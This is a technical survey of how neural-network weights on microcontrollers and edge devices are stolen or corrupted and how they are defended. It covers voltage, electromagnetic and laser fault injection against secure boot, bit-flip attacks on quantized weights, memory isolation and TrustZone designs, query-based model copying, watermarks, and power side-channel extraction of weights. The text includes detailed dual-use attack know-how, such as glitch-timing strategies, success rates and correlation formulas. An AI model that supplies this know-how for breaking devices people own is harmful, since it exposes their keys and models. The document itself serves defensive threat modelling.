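Fault injection can be very cheap. In the CCC talk *TrustZone-M(eh)*, the speaker promised to break the reference secure bootloader of Microchip's SAM L11 with about $5 of equipment. Manufacturers have since added protections. NXP, for example, gave some security settings a duplicate register. The firmware writes each setting twice, and the hardware raises an alarm if the copies differ, so an attack that skips only one write no longer works.

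Saß and colleagues built a device that injects several voltage faults during one start-up. To open the protected memory on NXP's chip, they had to skip the activation of two memory checks, skip the duplicate write, and then keep the processor in its privileged state when it moved on to ordinary code. Timing the faults was the hard part. They searched for each timing with a single fault and then combined the results, which took between 3.5 and 14 hours. An attacker can run this search on an identical chip with their own software, then use the timings on the real target.

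About 45% of attempts disabled one check, 2.5% disabled both, and 0.23% also defeated the duplicate register, so the register made success about 11 times less likely. About three in a million attempts succeeded completely. (A table in the paper gives a tenth of that rate, which does not fit the paper's timings.) A million attempts took a day and a half, so the attack succeeded about once every half day. Attacking chips from STMicroelectronics and Atmel required only some of these faults. NXP acknowledged the findings and worked with the researchers on a patch.

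Raspberry Pi had built the RP2350 with such attacks in mind. It has glitch detectors that halt the chip and a small coprocessor that double-checks critical steps. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* tells how the company offered $10,000 for a secret stored in the fuses. Nobody claimed the prize within the first month, so it extended the deadline and doubled the sum. It then received four valid entries, and a company it had hired found a fifth attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, describe all five:

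| Effect | Method | Raspberry Pi's response |
|---|---|---|
| The chip reads a fixed test value in place of its security settings and allows debugging | Cutting power to the fuse memory | Redesigned circuitry |
| The USB bootloader starts unsigned code | Voltage glitch | A fuse setting for existing chips, then new ROM code |
| The signature check covers the wrong data | Laser | No remedy for existing chips, then new ROM code |
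| A page of fuses stays readable | Two electromagnetic pulses | Disabling the USB bootloader on existing chips, then new ROM code |
| A microscope shows the contents of the fuses | Focused ion beam | No hardware fix, only advice on storing keys |

The glitch detectors missed the voltage attack because Raspberry Pi had calibrated them for the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, but the USB bootloader uses a slower one. They missed the electromagnetic pulses because they measure only at certain places on the chip, and a pulse can affect a small area elsewhere.

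Muench took several months, with many dead ends, to find the attack on the USB bootloader. Repeating a known attack takes much less work. In *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, mkesenheimer reports a 2.5% success rate for reading the RP2350's fuses with voltage glitches and estimates that about 50 attempts are enough, which gives a 72% chance of at least one success. Once somebody has published an attack, a threat model should therefore use the effort needed to repeat it.

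About a year after launching the RP2350, Raspberry Pi released a revised version, the A4, and withdrew the remaining stock of the original. By then it had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350, and the revision does not fix chips already in products.

A more expensive attack has since broken the A4. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) attacked a register that can override the flag that disables debugging, rather than the eight copies of the flag itself. The register holds each permission in a single bit. Plin used faint light from the register's circuits to narrow the search to a tiny part of the chip, then set two of the bits with a laser. The register's locks only block changes by software.

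Debug access alone did not expose the secret, because at every start the firmware closes the page of fuses that holds it. Plin used a rescue mode that halts the chip before the firmware runs, while the page was still open. Manufacturers can guard against this at no cost by storing the strictest permissions a product can tolerate in the fuses, rather than relying on firmware to tighten them later. This does not protect a key that the firmware itself has to read at start-up.

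Plin tested one chip, had to damage its package to reach the silicon, and used equipment worth about $250,000. Laser attacks can cost less. Saß and colleagues put a typical laser setup at around $100,000, and the winner who used a laser on the original RP2350 built a setup on a limited budget. After the contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of the cost of such attacks.

Espressif released the ESP32 V3 after fault attacks on earlier versions, but Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024) bypassed both its secure boot and its flash encryption with a single electromagnetic glitch. They altered the encrypted flash so that a checksum produced a number of their choice. The glitch then made the processor use that number as the address of its next instruction. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning Bypassing Secure Boot and Flash Encryption Using EMFI* (2023) confirms that the method can reopen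 a download mode that the manufacturer has permanently disabled.

Attackers can also recover keys while they are in use. According to Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning AES Key Recovery Using Voltage Fault Injection on ESP32-S3* (2026), a voltage glitch during encryption makes that chip produce corrupted output, from which an attacker can work out the key. The flaw is in the general encryption circuit, not the one that protects the flash, so it matters for a model that the application decrypts itself. Buyers may not know which chip their product contains. *Espressif AES Key Extraction Using Voltage Glitch*, from the radio-module maker u-blox, lists two u-blox product series that contain the affected chip and three others, built on related chips, that are probably vulnerable.

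A published attack that works on one unit may fail on another. Engineers at Grand Idea Studio, who wanted to recover cryptocurrency from locked devices with STM32 microcontrollers, could not reproduce some published attacks. They criticize earlier researchers for testing too few chips and warn that a failed attempt can erase the data. This is somewhat reassuring for manufacturers, but only if each device holds its own key.

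### Faults in the weights

Faults can also change the weights without touching the boot process. Quantized weights are usually signed 8-bit integers from −128 to 127. The lowest bit is worth 1, each following bit twice as much, and the top bit −128. The number 5 is 00000101 in this notation, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. Flipping other bits does less:

| Bit flipped | Its value | The weight 5 becomes |
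|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth | 8 | 13 |
| Seventh | 64 | 69 |
| Top | −128 | −123 |

With a step size of 0.008 and no offset, flipping the top bit changes a weight from 0.04 to −0.98. A connection that had little effect now has a strong effect in the opposite direction. The integer format still limits the damage. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.04 into a number with 38 digits.

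In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared number formats by firing electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held image classifiers. One pulse made the floating-point models almost useless, while a large 8-bit model, VGG-11, was still around 70% accurate. But VGG-11 has more than 100 million weights, far too many to fit on a microcontroller. In an earlier experiment they cite, pulses on a TinyML board cut the accuracy of small 8-bit models by up to 40%. Smaller models have fewer spare weights to compensate for damaged ones.

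These pulses hit bits more or less at random, but an attacker who can choose the bits needs to flip very few. Breier and colleagues cite a simulation in which about 13 flipped bits reduced a quantized model's accuracy to nearly zero, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) mentions an attack that needs only one critical bit on average. Both results assume the attacker uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in the main memory of phones and computers by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Most microcontrollers use a different kind of memory, so the risk is greater for a camera that runs Linux than for a vibration sensor. On a microcontroller, skipping an instruction may be easier than flipping chosen bits. Breier and colleagues describe a test on a Cortex-M4 chip in which skipping one instruction during inference changed the model's answer.

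Checksums catch many of these faults and need little storage or computation. Four bytes for every kilobyte of weights add 0.4% to the model's size. If the check takes ten processor cycles per byte, a 120 MHz chip can check 400 KB in about 33 milliseconds. The overhead Kiri and colleagues report suggests that an inference on their prototype takes about 1.2 seconds, so checking before every inference would add roughly 3% to that time. However, an attacker who can rewrite the flash can also rewrite an ordinary checksum, so the device still needs the signed hash.

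Running the whole inference twice doubles its time and energy, which is seldom practical on a battery-powered device. It catches a fault that happens during one of the runs, but if the stored weights are wrong, both runs give the same wrong answer. A compromise that uses less time and energy is to check the weights and repeat only the last step, where the scores become a decision. Protecting only the most sensitive parts of a model can also work well. In a simulation that Breier and colleagues cite, selective redundancy improved fault tolerance by about 96%.

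### Defences and false alarms

Repeating a security check forces an attacker to inject more faults, but only if the copies are far enough apart. When Saß and colleagues attacked two neighbouring instructions, one long glitch skipped both in 24% of attempts, while two short glitches did so in 15%. NCC Group explains that a processor works on several instructions at once, so one disturbance can affect neighbouring instructions. Developers should separate the checks and inspect the finished machine code, because a compiler may remove a check that looks redundant. In the attack on the RP2350's USB bootloader, the way the compiler happened to arrange the instructions helped create the weakness.

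Random delays make it harder to time a glitch. Saß and colleagues calculate that if each of two checks comes after a random delay of 0 to 9 clock cycles, the 100 possible combinations make a double glitch 100 times less likely to succeed. The RP2350 also has random delays, but the company that Raspberry Pi hired found that measurements of the chip can reveal them, so an attacker can wait for a delay to end.

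Slowing down restarts may be a better use of time. At three successes per million attempts, an attacker needs about 333,000 attempts on average. A fixed ten-second wait before each start would lengthen the average attack from half a day to 39 days, unless the attacker can skip the wait. The delay would hardly affect a doorbell that restarts a few times a year, but it would not suit a sensor that restarts whenever it wakes up.

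Voltage sensors respond to the disturbance itself and catch many glitches, but even at their most sensitive setting the RP2350's detectors missed enough to leave attacks feasible. Saß and colleagues split one glitch into two shorter ones to get past a sensor that measured at intervals. A more sensitive setting catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, for example when a cold battery's voltage dips as the radio switches on.

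The right sensitivity depends on what the device does after an alarm. The RP2350 halts, and other chips can erase their keys. Erasure protects the model best, but anyone who can trigger the sensor can then disable the device for good. False alarms also trigger erasure. If a sensor raises one false alarm per device every ten years, a fleet of 10,000 has about 1,000 a year. With erasure, each one disables a device and requires a technician's visit, whereas a restart takes a few seconds.

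Erasure is therefore a poor default for most products and a dangerous one for a heart monitor. A monitor could instead restart, record the event and keep its basic alarm working without the protected model. But a restart still interrupts monitoring, and an attacker who stays close can trigger it repeatedly. A manufacturer that chooses erasure should use it only in response to signs of tampering that are hard to produce by accident or from a distance, such as an opened case.

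## Keeping the model's weights away from other software on the device

Secure boot keeps out unsigned software, but signed software still has bugs. A doorbell's firmware contains radio code, a command parser and usually libraries from several suppliers, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in any of them may be able to run their own code. Whether that code can read the model depends on how well the developer has separated the weights from everything else. These are the main options, from weakest to strongest:

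| Option | What hostile software can still read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file | The whole model | None |
| Encrypted file, decrypted into ordinary memory | The whole model, once the device has loaded it | Memory for the decrypted copy |
| Memory-protection regions | The whole model, if it gains full privileges | Careful configuration |
| Part of the model in a TEE | The layers outside the TEE | More trusted code, and switching in and out of the TEE |
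| The whole inference protected | Only the answers | Memory and, on larger devices, speed |

### Plain and encrypted files

Many developers have left their models unprotected. In 2019, researchers took apart 16,500 Android apps and extracted 211 models. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model theft, reports that developers had obfuscated (disguised the structure of) 39.2% of these models and encrypted 19.2%. Between 42% and 61% had neither protection, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A 2021 study of three app stores found that 34% to 76% of models were unprotected, depending on the store. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites the same study as finding that 41% of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected and that the researchers could still extract 66% of the protected ones.

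These counts are at least five years old, and none covers microcontrollers. A microcontroller's firmware is harder to obtain than a phone app, but developers who rely on that difficulty have little reason to encrypt their models, so encryption may be no more common. An undocumented file format is a weak substitute for encryption. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) collected the models built into Apple's operating systems from firmware images, although Apple does not document the format.

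Encrypting the model file protects the weights from someone who can only copy the device's storage. Samsung and Apple both offer this for phone apps, but the apps decrypt the model into ordinary memory before using it. The 2021 researchers monitored apps as they ran and copied the decrypted weights, in one case despite three layers of encryption. Some apps also included the decryption key.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless consider encryption highly effective against large-scale theft, because copying a model from memory takes separate work for each app. This benefits an app store with thousands of models more than a company that sells one kind of doorbell, because a thief who wants the doorbell's model has to copy it only once.

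Obfuscation has a similar limit, because the disguised model must still compute the same answers. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security on phones, reports that attackers recovered 52.52% of the weights when a tool called DynaMO was used, down from 98.76%, but the tool increased working memory use by 28.1%. Another tool, ModelObfuscator, made apps at least 3.2 MB larger, which is more than the total storage of the microcontroller boards described earlier.

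### Memory-protection regions

Where a chip supports it, memory protection is the lowest-overhead way to keep decrypted weights from the rest of the firmware. The developer divides the software into more and less privileged parts and gives the chip a list of address ranges and their permissions. If the radio code tries to read the weights, the chip blocks it. Arm microcontrollers do this with a memory protection unit. RISC-V, an open processor design, has an equivalent called physical memory protection (PMP), but chipmakers may leave it out. They may also leave out every privilege level except machine mode, which can access everything by default.

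In *Model theft attack against a tinyML application*, Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024) showed how a model can be stolen from a chip that lacks both. They used X-HEEP, an open-source RISC-V microcontroller for low-power devices, with a small model that recognises handwritten digits. In the code that receives commands, they planted a common kind of bug that made it trust the input length stated by the sender. An oversized input then let them run their own code, which sent the contents of the data memory out through the serial port. Finding the right memory address took about half an hour. The model was easy to spot in the copied data because its standard file format has a recognisable marker near the beginning.

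The researchers planted the bug themselves, so the experiment shows that one such bug is enough to expose the weights, but not how common such bugs are. They propose running the inference runtime in machine mode and the command code in the less privileged user mode, with a PMP region that lets only machine mode read the weights. User mode should also have no direct access to the serial port.

This would have stopped the attack, but it gives the inference runtime control of the whole chip. The runtime is a large library that processes input from outside, so a bug in it could expose the weights along with everything else. The protection unit also normally checks only the processor's memory accesses. The copying circuit that moves camera frames into memory may bypass it, so less privileged code should not be able to program that circuit.

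### How TrustZone-M divides the chip

TrustZone-M provides a stronger barrier that keeps out even the operating system. It labels each region of memory, and each peripheral such as a camera interface, as Secure or Non-Secure. Code in the Secure World can use both kinds, while code in the Normal World can use only Non-Secure ones. A map built into the chip and a programmable table called the Security Attribution Unit determine the labels. Secure World code fills in the table at start-up and can change it later.

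The Normal World can call the Secure World only at designated entry points, and an attempt to jump anywhere else in Secure code fails. An application can use an entry point to request a signature on a message, for example, and receive it without seeing the key.

The simplest way to protect a model would be to put it in the Secure World with the inference runtime, but the memory there is usually too small. Kiri and colleagues used the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board, which has 512 KB of flash and 256 KB of working memory, of which the Secure World had 64 KB. Their image classifier takes up 76 KB even after quantization, before counting intermediate results. They write that compact models need "orders of magnitude" more memory than a Secure World offers, though their own model is only about a fifth too large. A developer may be able to give the Secure World more memory, but this leaves less for the rest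 of the firmware.

Encryption causes part of the memory shortage because the device keeps an encrypted copy of the weights in flash and a decrypted one in working memory. A developer who trusts the chip's readout protection could store the weights unencrypted in Secure flash and use working memory only for intermediate results. Normal World software still could not read the weights, but a thief who defeated the readout protection would get them without having to decrypt anything.

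Even if a model fits in the Secure World, running it there requires a lot of code. Kiri and colleagues' all-Secure version had 34,865 lines of code in the Secure World, mostly from a neural-network library. The device's keys and update checks are usually there too, so a single flaw in that library could expose them as well as the model.

### Splitting the model

Designers have therefore tried to protect only the most sensitive layers. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential example, ran selected layers in TrustZone on larger Arm processors and left the others in the Normal World. It was designed mainly to counter membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. The last layers reveal the most about membership, so protecting them brings a large benefit while using little memory.

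Later designers used the same idea to prevent theft, often splitting the model for speed. The fast accelerators in phones and computers are usually outside the TEE, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *TEESlice* that running a whole model inside it can make the model up to 50 times slower. On most microcontrollers, the same processor core runs both worlds, so the main reason to split a model is memory.

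A split protects against theft only if the exposed layers are of little use without the hidden ones. Li and colleagues object that developers often start from a public model and retrain it on private data. An attacker can download the same public model, replace its layers with the exposed ones from the device, and keep the public versions of the layers they cannot see. They then query the device a limited number of times and use its answers to train this hybrid. Li and colleagues allowed fewer queries than 1% of the training data. One of their tests used ResNet18, a common image classifier, on pictures in ten categories:

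| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.9% |
| Last layer in the TEE, as in DarkneTZ | 87.6% |
| TEESlice | 31.4% |
| Whole model in the TEE | 19.9% |

Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, stolen copies of models protected by DarkneTZ were on average 4.27 times as accurate as stolen copies of fully protected models, compared with 4.57 times for models with no protection.

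The comparison is slightly unfair to DarkneTZ, which was meant to protect training data and hid only one layer in this test. Li and colleagues therefore moved more of the final layers into the TEE until the thief gained no advantage from the layers left outside. In 12 of the 20 combinations, they had to move the entire model. The amount they had to move also varied so much between models and datasets that a developer could find it only by running the attack.

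TEESlice divides the model before training it. The developer keeps a public model unchanged, adds small private "slices" between its layers, and trains only the slices on private data. A pruning step then removes slices as long as the accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The remaining slices run inside the TEE, and most of the public model runs outside, where an attacker can learn only what they could already download. On average, 3.44% of the computation had to run inside the TEE.

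Li and colleagues consider this as secure as protecting the whole model. Their own results are slightly worse on average, with stolen copies 1.32 times as accurate as when the whole model is protected, but still far better than those of any older scheme they tested.

TEESlice is designed for devices with graphics processors and may not suit a microcontroller. Data would have to cross between the secure and normal worlds at many layers, and Kiri and colleagues expect the switching to add substantial overhead. TEESlice also encrypts the data that cross the boundary with single-use random numbers, which have to be stored or generated. Even on a microcontroller, a developer who retrained a public model should assume that the attacker has the original. A model trained from scratch gives the attacker no such starting point, although the attacker can still copy the exposed layers.

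Other schemes give the accelerator disguised weights and let the TEE correct the results. To keep this fast, designers use disguises that are quick to compute, such as reordering and rescaling, but these leave patterns behind. Li and colleagues recovered 95% of the weights disguised by one scheme, ShadowNet. ArrowCloak, a later scheme for language models, was a response to such attacks, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents a way to break it too.

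Buyers should also check what a scheme is meant to protect. Slalom keeps a user's inputs private and checks the accelerator's calculations, but Oesch and colleagues point out that it still exposes the weights to the accelerator. *Amulet* (2025) reports that Slalom slows ResNet18 by a factor of 14.

### A third environment between the two worlds

VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the inference code out of the Secure World while still shielding it from the Normal World. It relies on the fact that the Secure World can relabel memory while the device is running:

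1. In the factory, the manufacturer gives the Secure World a hash of the inference code and any unencrypted layers, the key to the encrypted layers, and a public key for checking the model owner's instructions.
2. At the start of a session, the Secure World labels an area of ordinary memory as Secure, checks the hash and decrypts the private layers into that area. The Normal World can no longer read it.
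3. For each inference, the Secure World switches off interrupts, the signals that let other code break in. It then relabels the area as Non-Secure and starts the inference code.
4. When the inference ends, the Secure World erases the temporary data and labels the area as Secure again, before it switches interrupts back on.

The area is therefore Non-Secure only while its own code is running, and no other software can run then because the chip has a single processor core. Because the inference code runs without Secure privileges, a bug in it could leak the model but not the keys in the Secure World. The chip must also be able to restrict its copying circuits. Otherwise, a transfer the Normal World set up earlier could read the weights during inference.

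VECODI can also limit how many times someone uses the model. The model's owner signs a permission that names a user and a maximum number of inferences, and the user signs each request together with a counter. The Secure World refuses requests that exceed the limit or reuse an old counter value.

A user can also ask for proof that a result is genuine, and the Secure World signs the result together with the identity of the model, the inference code and the counter. The same protected code reads the sensor and runs the model, so malware in the Normal World cannot substitute another picture in between. Whoever checks the signature does not need to see the picture, which protects privacy if the camera is in someone's home. However, the proof shows only that the code read the camera's connection, so VECODI would also sign results based on pictures from an imitation camera like the one in *Breaking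 TinyML*.

Kiri and colleagues measured these times on the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q:

| Step | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a user | 457 ms | For each new permission |
| Preparing the protected area | 77 ms | Once per session |
| Inference | 1,162 ms | Every time |
| Signing a proof | 230 ms | For each result that needs one |
| Erasing the protected area | 3 ms | Once per session |

Isolation alone made the inference only 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, longer than in a comparison version without it. A proof adds about 20% to the time of an inference, which would matter for a battery-powered sensor that needed a proof for every result. Symmetric cryptography would be faster, but everyone who checks proofs would then need the device's secret key.

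VECODI has 1,523 lines of trusted code, 95.64% fewer than a version that runs entirely in the Secure World. Kiri and colleagues present this as a reduction from earlier TEE designs, but they built the comparison version themselves. The reduction may well be similar compared with split designs, because those also need an inference library in the Secure World.

In the test, VECODI encrypted only the last three layers, about half of the model by size, and left the earlier layers readable in flash. TEESlice's objection therefore applies if the model was derived from a public one. Developers can avoid this problem by using VECODI to encrypt the whole model. If the preparation time keeps growing at the measured rate, preparing all 76 KB would take about 140 ms per session, and the decrypted model would occupy 76 of the 192 KB of Normal World memory. For a model of this size, encrypting everything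 seems better than guessing which layers are sensitive.

More seriously, the device ignores interrupts for more than a second during each inference. A doorbell can probably tolerate this, but a heart monitor that must react to a new signal may not be able to. Kiri and colleagues suggest a way to allow interrupts but have not built it.

VECODI's guarantees also exclude attacks that only stop the device from working and physical attacks, such as power measurement and fault injection. They therefore don't cover the voltage glitches that Saß and colleagues used to open protected memory on TrustZone-M chips. The prototype blocked attempts to read protected memory, replay a request and exceed the limit. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because there was only one test for each type of attack.

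### Copying a model by asking it questions

None of these barriers stops an attacker from training an imitation of the model on the device's answers, as in *Breaking TinyML*. Nayan and colleagues note that this works even if the device reveals only a label. An attacker learns more per query from scores such as "83% person", so a product that does not need to show them should hide them.

An attacker who makes too few queries gets a poor imitation of the model. In the ResNet18 test, an attacker with a public model reached only 19.9% accuracy against a fully protected model, compared with 10% for guessing. The imitation in *Breaking TinyML* took 50,000 queries, though attackers can need fewer if they choose the most informative inputs.

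A limit on the total number of inferences, like VECODI's, is useful only if honest users need far fewer than a thief. A doorbell that checks one frame per second runs 86,400 inferences a day, so any limit that lets it work normally also lets a thief make 50,000 queries within a day. A handheld skin scanner that makes 20 scans a day could have a yearly limit of 7,300 without affecting its owner, and a thief would then need almost seven years to make 50,000 queries. A thief with seven scanners could still finish in about a year by combining the answers.

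Other defences try to recognise or mislead the attacker. PRADA checks successive queries for unusual patterns. In tests it often detected every attack, but Nayan and colleagues describe a later attack that avoids such detection by using natural-looking images. PRADA also needs memory to store earlier inputs for comparison. Prediction Poison slightly distorts the model's scores. It reduced the accuracy of imitations by up to 65% and that of the original model by 1–2%, but it gives little protection to a device whose only output is one pin switching on or off.

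### Locks and watermarks for stolen models

A hardware-locked model works properly only on a chip that holds the right secret key. For example, the chip could reverse the sign of certain intermediate results according to the bits of the key, and the developer could train the model to expect this. Someone who copies the weights to another chip gets poor answers. In a design by Huang and colleagues, accuracy fell to between 1% and 9.5% with a wrong key. The design needs special circuitry, so developers who buy standard microcontrollers can't use it.

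The lock can fail even if nobody reads the key from the chip. Oesch and colleagues cite HPNN, a locking scheme from 2020. In 2024, other researchers recovered information about its key by combining the locked model's structure and weights with queries that returned scores. The weights contained clues to the key because they had been trained to work with it. A lock also doesn't stop an attacker who keeps the original device from querying it.

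A stolen copy's low accuracy before retraining is a poor measure of a lock's strength, because a thief can retrain the copy. Huang and colleagues report that their scheme, NNSplitter, lowers a copy's accuracy to 10% by hiding 0.002% of the weights. Li and colleagues tested a related scheme, though not NNSplitter itself, that hides the largest 1% of weights. After retraining, the stolen copies were 3.85 times as accurate as copies of a fully protected model. A manufacturer considering a lock should ask how well a copy works after a thief has spent a few days retraining it with the help of a public model and some data.

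Watermarks help an owner prove that another model is a copy of theirs. The owner either hides a pattern in the weights or trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. The second method is more practical when the suspected copy is in a sealed product, because the owner only has to give it the secret inputs and check the answers. If the model answers just "person" or "no person", an unrelated model might match each secret answer by luck about half the time. The chance of it matching twenty in a row would then be about one in a million, provided its answers behave like coin tosses.

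A shared watermark identifies the manufacturer. To find out which device leaked the model, the manufacturer has to give every device a different mark, which means producing, testing and signing a slightly different model for each. Oesch and colleagues warn that thieves may compare several copies to find the marks, and that a faulty scheme could implicate an innocent customer.

Retraining or pruning a model may also weaken its watermark. Huang and colleagues add that a thief can convert the model to another format or filter its inputs and outputs so that the secret inputs no longer work. If the thief only uses the model privately, the owner cannot test it.

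Ownership of a model can also be disputed. A tool called THEMIS can add a watermark to a finished model without access to the original training process. According to Huang and colleagues, it succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, though it could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 12.76% when labelled data were missing. An owner who forgot to add a watermark before release could use THEMIS, but a thief could also use it to claim a stolen model. Owners should therefore deposit a dated hash of the original model and its secret inputs with an independent party before the first device ships.

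## Measuring and reducing leakage through power and radio emissions

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, and its changing currents also give off weak radio waves. An attacker who records either can work out a model's weights without reading the device's memory. This is a side-channel attack, an attack that extracts a secret from physical effects of a computation, such as power use, emissions or timing. A trusted execution environment does not prevent it, and the device's software cannot detect a probe held above the chip.

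*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes a timing attack on networks that skip multiplications by zero to save time. The number of skipped steps depends on the input, so the running time alone helps an observer predict the model's answer. A developer can prevent this by making the network carry out every multiplication, but it then loses the time that skipping saved. Attackers who want the weights usually measure power or radio emissions instead.

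### How a multiplication gives away a weight

A digital circuit uses energy mainly when its wires and memory cells switch between 0 and 1. If they start at zero, storing a number takes energy roughly in proportion to the number of ones in its binary form. If a new number replaces an old one, the energy depends on how many bits change.

An attacker who knows the input can therefore test guesses for the secret weight. They multiply each guess by many inputs, count the ones in the products, and check whether the counts rise and fall with the measured power. In this invented example, the real weight is 3:

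| Input | Measured power | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 41 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 29 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 22 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.99 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

The last row uses the ordinary correlation coefficient,

*r*(*w*) = Σ(*hᵢ* − *h̄*)(*tᵢ* − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*hᵢ* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²],

where *hᵢ* is the number of ones that the guess *w* predicts for input *i*, *tᵢ* is the measured power, and the bars mark averages. A value near 1 means that prediction and measurement move together. Real measurements contain far more noise, so attackers need hundreds to millions of traces instead of four.

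A guess of 6 scores as well as a guess of 3 because doubling a binary number moves its ones one place to the left without changing how many there are. The attacker can tell the two guesses apart later, when the processor adds the product to a running total, because 3 and 6 change different bits of that total. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) could not recover a weight from the first product on their test circuit. They succeeded one step later by guessing two 8-bit weights together, which required testing 65,536 pairs.

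A template attack adds a practice phase. The attacker loads known weights onto a device of the same type and learns the average power *μ*(*h*) for each number of ones *h*, along with the variance of the noise, *σ*². They then give each guess for the real target the score

*L*(*w*) = −Σ(*tᵢ* − *μ*(*hᵢ*))² / 2*σ*²

and choose the guess with the highest score. In practice they combine several moments from each trace. Practising takes time, but the attacker may then need fewer traces of the target.

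Both methods find the weights one or a few at a time, and the same set of traces can be used for many weights if the inputs vary enough. Once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can calculate the inputs to the second layer and continue. A wrong weight early on introduces errors into the predictions for later layers.

### An exact weight from a microcontroller

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used templates to recover a 32-bit floating-point weight exactly from a board with an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They recorded 50,000 practice traces, changing all the network's weights at random after every 100, so the templates had to work whatever the other weights were.

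A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, too many to test comfortably one by one. Fillo and colleagues first tested 40,001 values between −2 and 2, using only the most significant bits of each product. They then searched around the six best candidates and finally tested individual 32-bit numbers near the best one. In all, they tested about 64,000 candidates. Five of the six finalists were the true weight with its sign reversed or divided by 2, 4, 8 or 16, the same kind of lookalike as 3 and 6 in the table.

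The attack recovered every bit of the weight in 64% of trials with 38 traces and in 99% with 171. With 263 or more traces, it succeeded in every trial. At one inference per second, collecting 263 traces takes less than five minutes.

The experiment covered only one weight, 1.43, the first of 67 in a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. The success rates come from 100 random selections of traces of that weight, so they don't show whether other weights are harder to recover. Fillo and colleagues also used the same board for practice and attack, whereas a thief would practise on a different unit, whose power use would differ slightly. Their firmware raised a signal on a pin at the start of each inference, which triggered the recorder at exactly the right moment. The firmware also did floating-point arithmetic in software, although the chip has a circuit for it, and the many small steps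 gave the attacker several moments to measure.

Even so, a few hundred traces seems a realistic order of magnitude for a small, unprotected processor. The attack in *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) needed 150 to 670 traces per weight on Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor, without practising on known weights. It too had a signal marking the start of the calculation, and the test program had only five weights. TinyML products mostly use 8-bit weights, so each weight has only 256 possible values.

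Several hundred traces from the same processor also revealed a key for AES, the standard method of symmetric encryption. Encrypting a model may therefore make it easier to steal if the decryption code is unprotected, because an attacker who recovers one short key can decrypt all the weights.

### Larger and faster devices

Accelerators do many multiplications at once, so a measurement of the whole chip's power combines the power used by all of them. Brosch and colleagues tested how well this hides a model's weights, using an FPGA running at a slow 1 MHz. With eight or more multiplication units running in parallel, they could not identify any correct weight from 100,000 traces. In a simulation without measurement noise, the limit was about 15 units.

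This protection is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can hold a small probe near one part of the chip and may not need to know the chip's design in advance. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) identified an FPGA accelerator's number format and degree of parallelism with over 95% accuracy. However, the researchers had only eight configurations to choose from and placed their own sensor circuit on the same chip.

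In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used a radio probe beside the chip to attack two small Nvidia computers that have graphics processors. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image classifier. This took up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer with up to 3 million traces.

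The later layers were harder to attack on the Orin Nano because its processor adds four products in one step, so an attacker must guess four 8-bit weights together, or about 4.3 billion combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero would leave one weight to guess, but an attacker can control the inputs to the first layer much more easily than those to later layers. Computing time is another obstacle. On the Jetson Nano, each weight took about six minutes to calculate, so a million weights would take 11 years on one machine or six weeks on 100.

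Horvath and colleagues knew the model's structure, had an identical device to practice on, and replaced the heat sinks with a fan to reach the chips. They think stealing a full model is beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access, which is difficult for a company that mounts its cameras on lamp posts.

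*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) greatly reduced the number of traces needed. A neural network uses each weight many times with different parts of the input, and a graphics processor performs many of these multiplications at the same moment. By predicting their combined power use, the attack recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a small network on the Orin Nano. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. For one weight, combining data from three moments in the calculation reduced this to about 10,000. The attack still required choosing inputs that were mostly zero, and *Kraken* also found stealing a whole model very demanding.

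*Kraken* also reports measurements of a desktop graphics card running a language model, taken from a metre away through glass. After 2 million traces, the correct value for a weight ranked first, fifth or twelfth among 5,106 candidates, depending on the part of the model. The researchers assumed they already knew the seven preceding weights, and they call exploiting this leakage "not yet practical". On this evidence, a manufacturer need not plan for weight theft from across a room.

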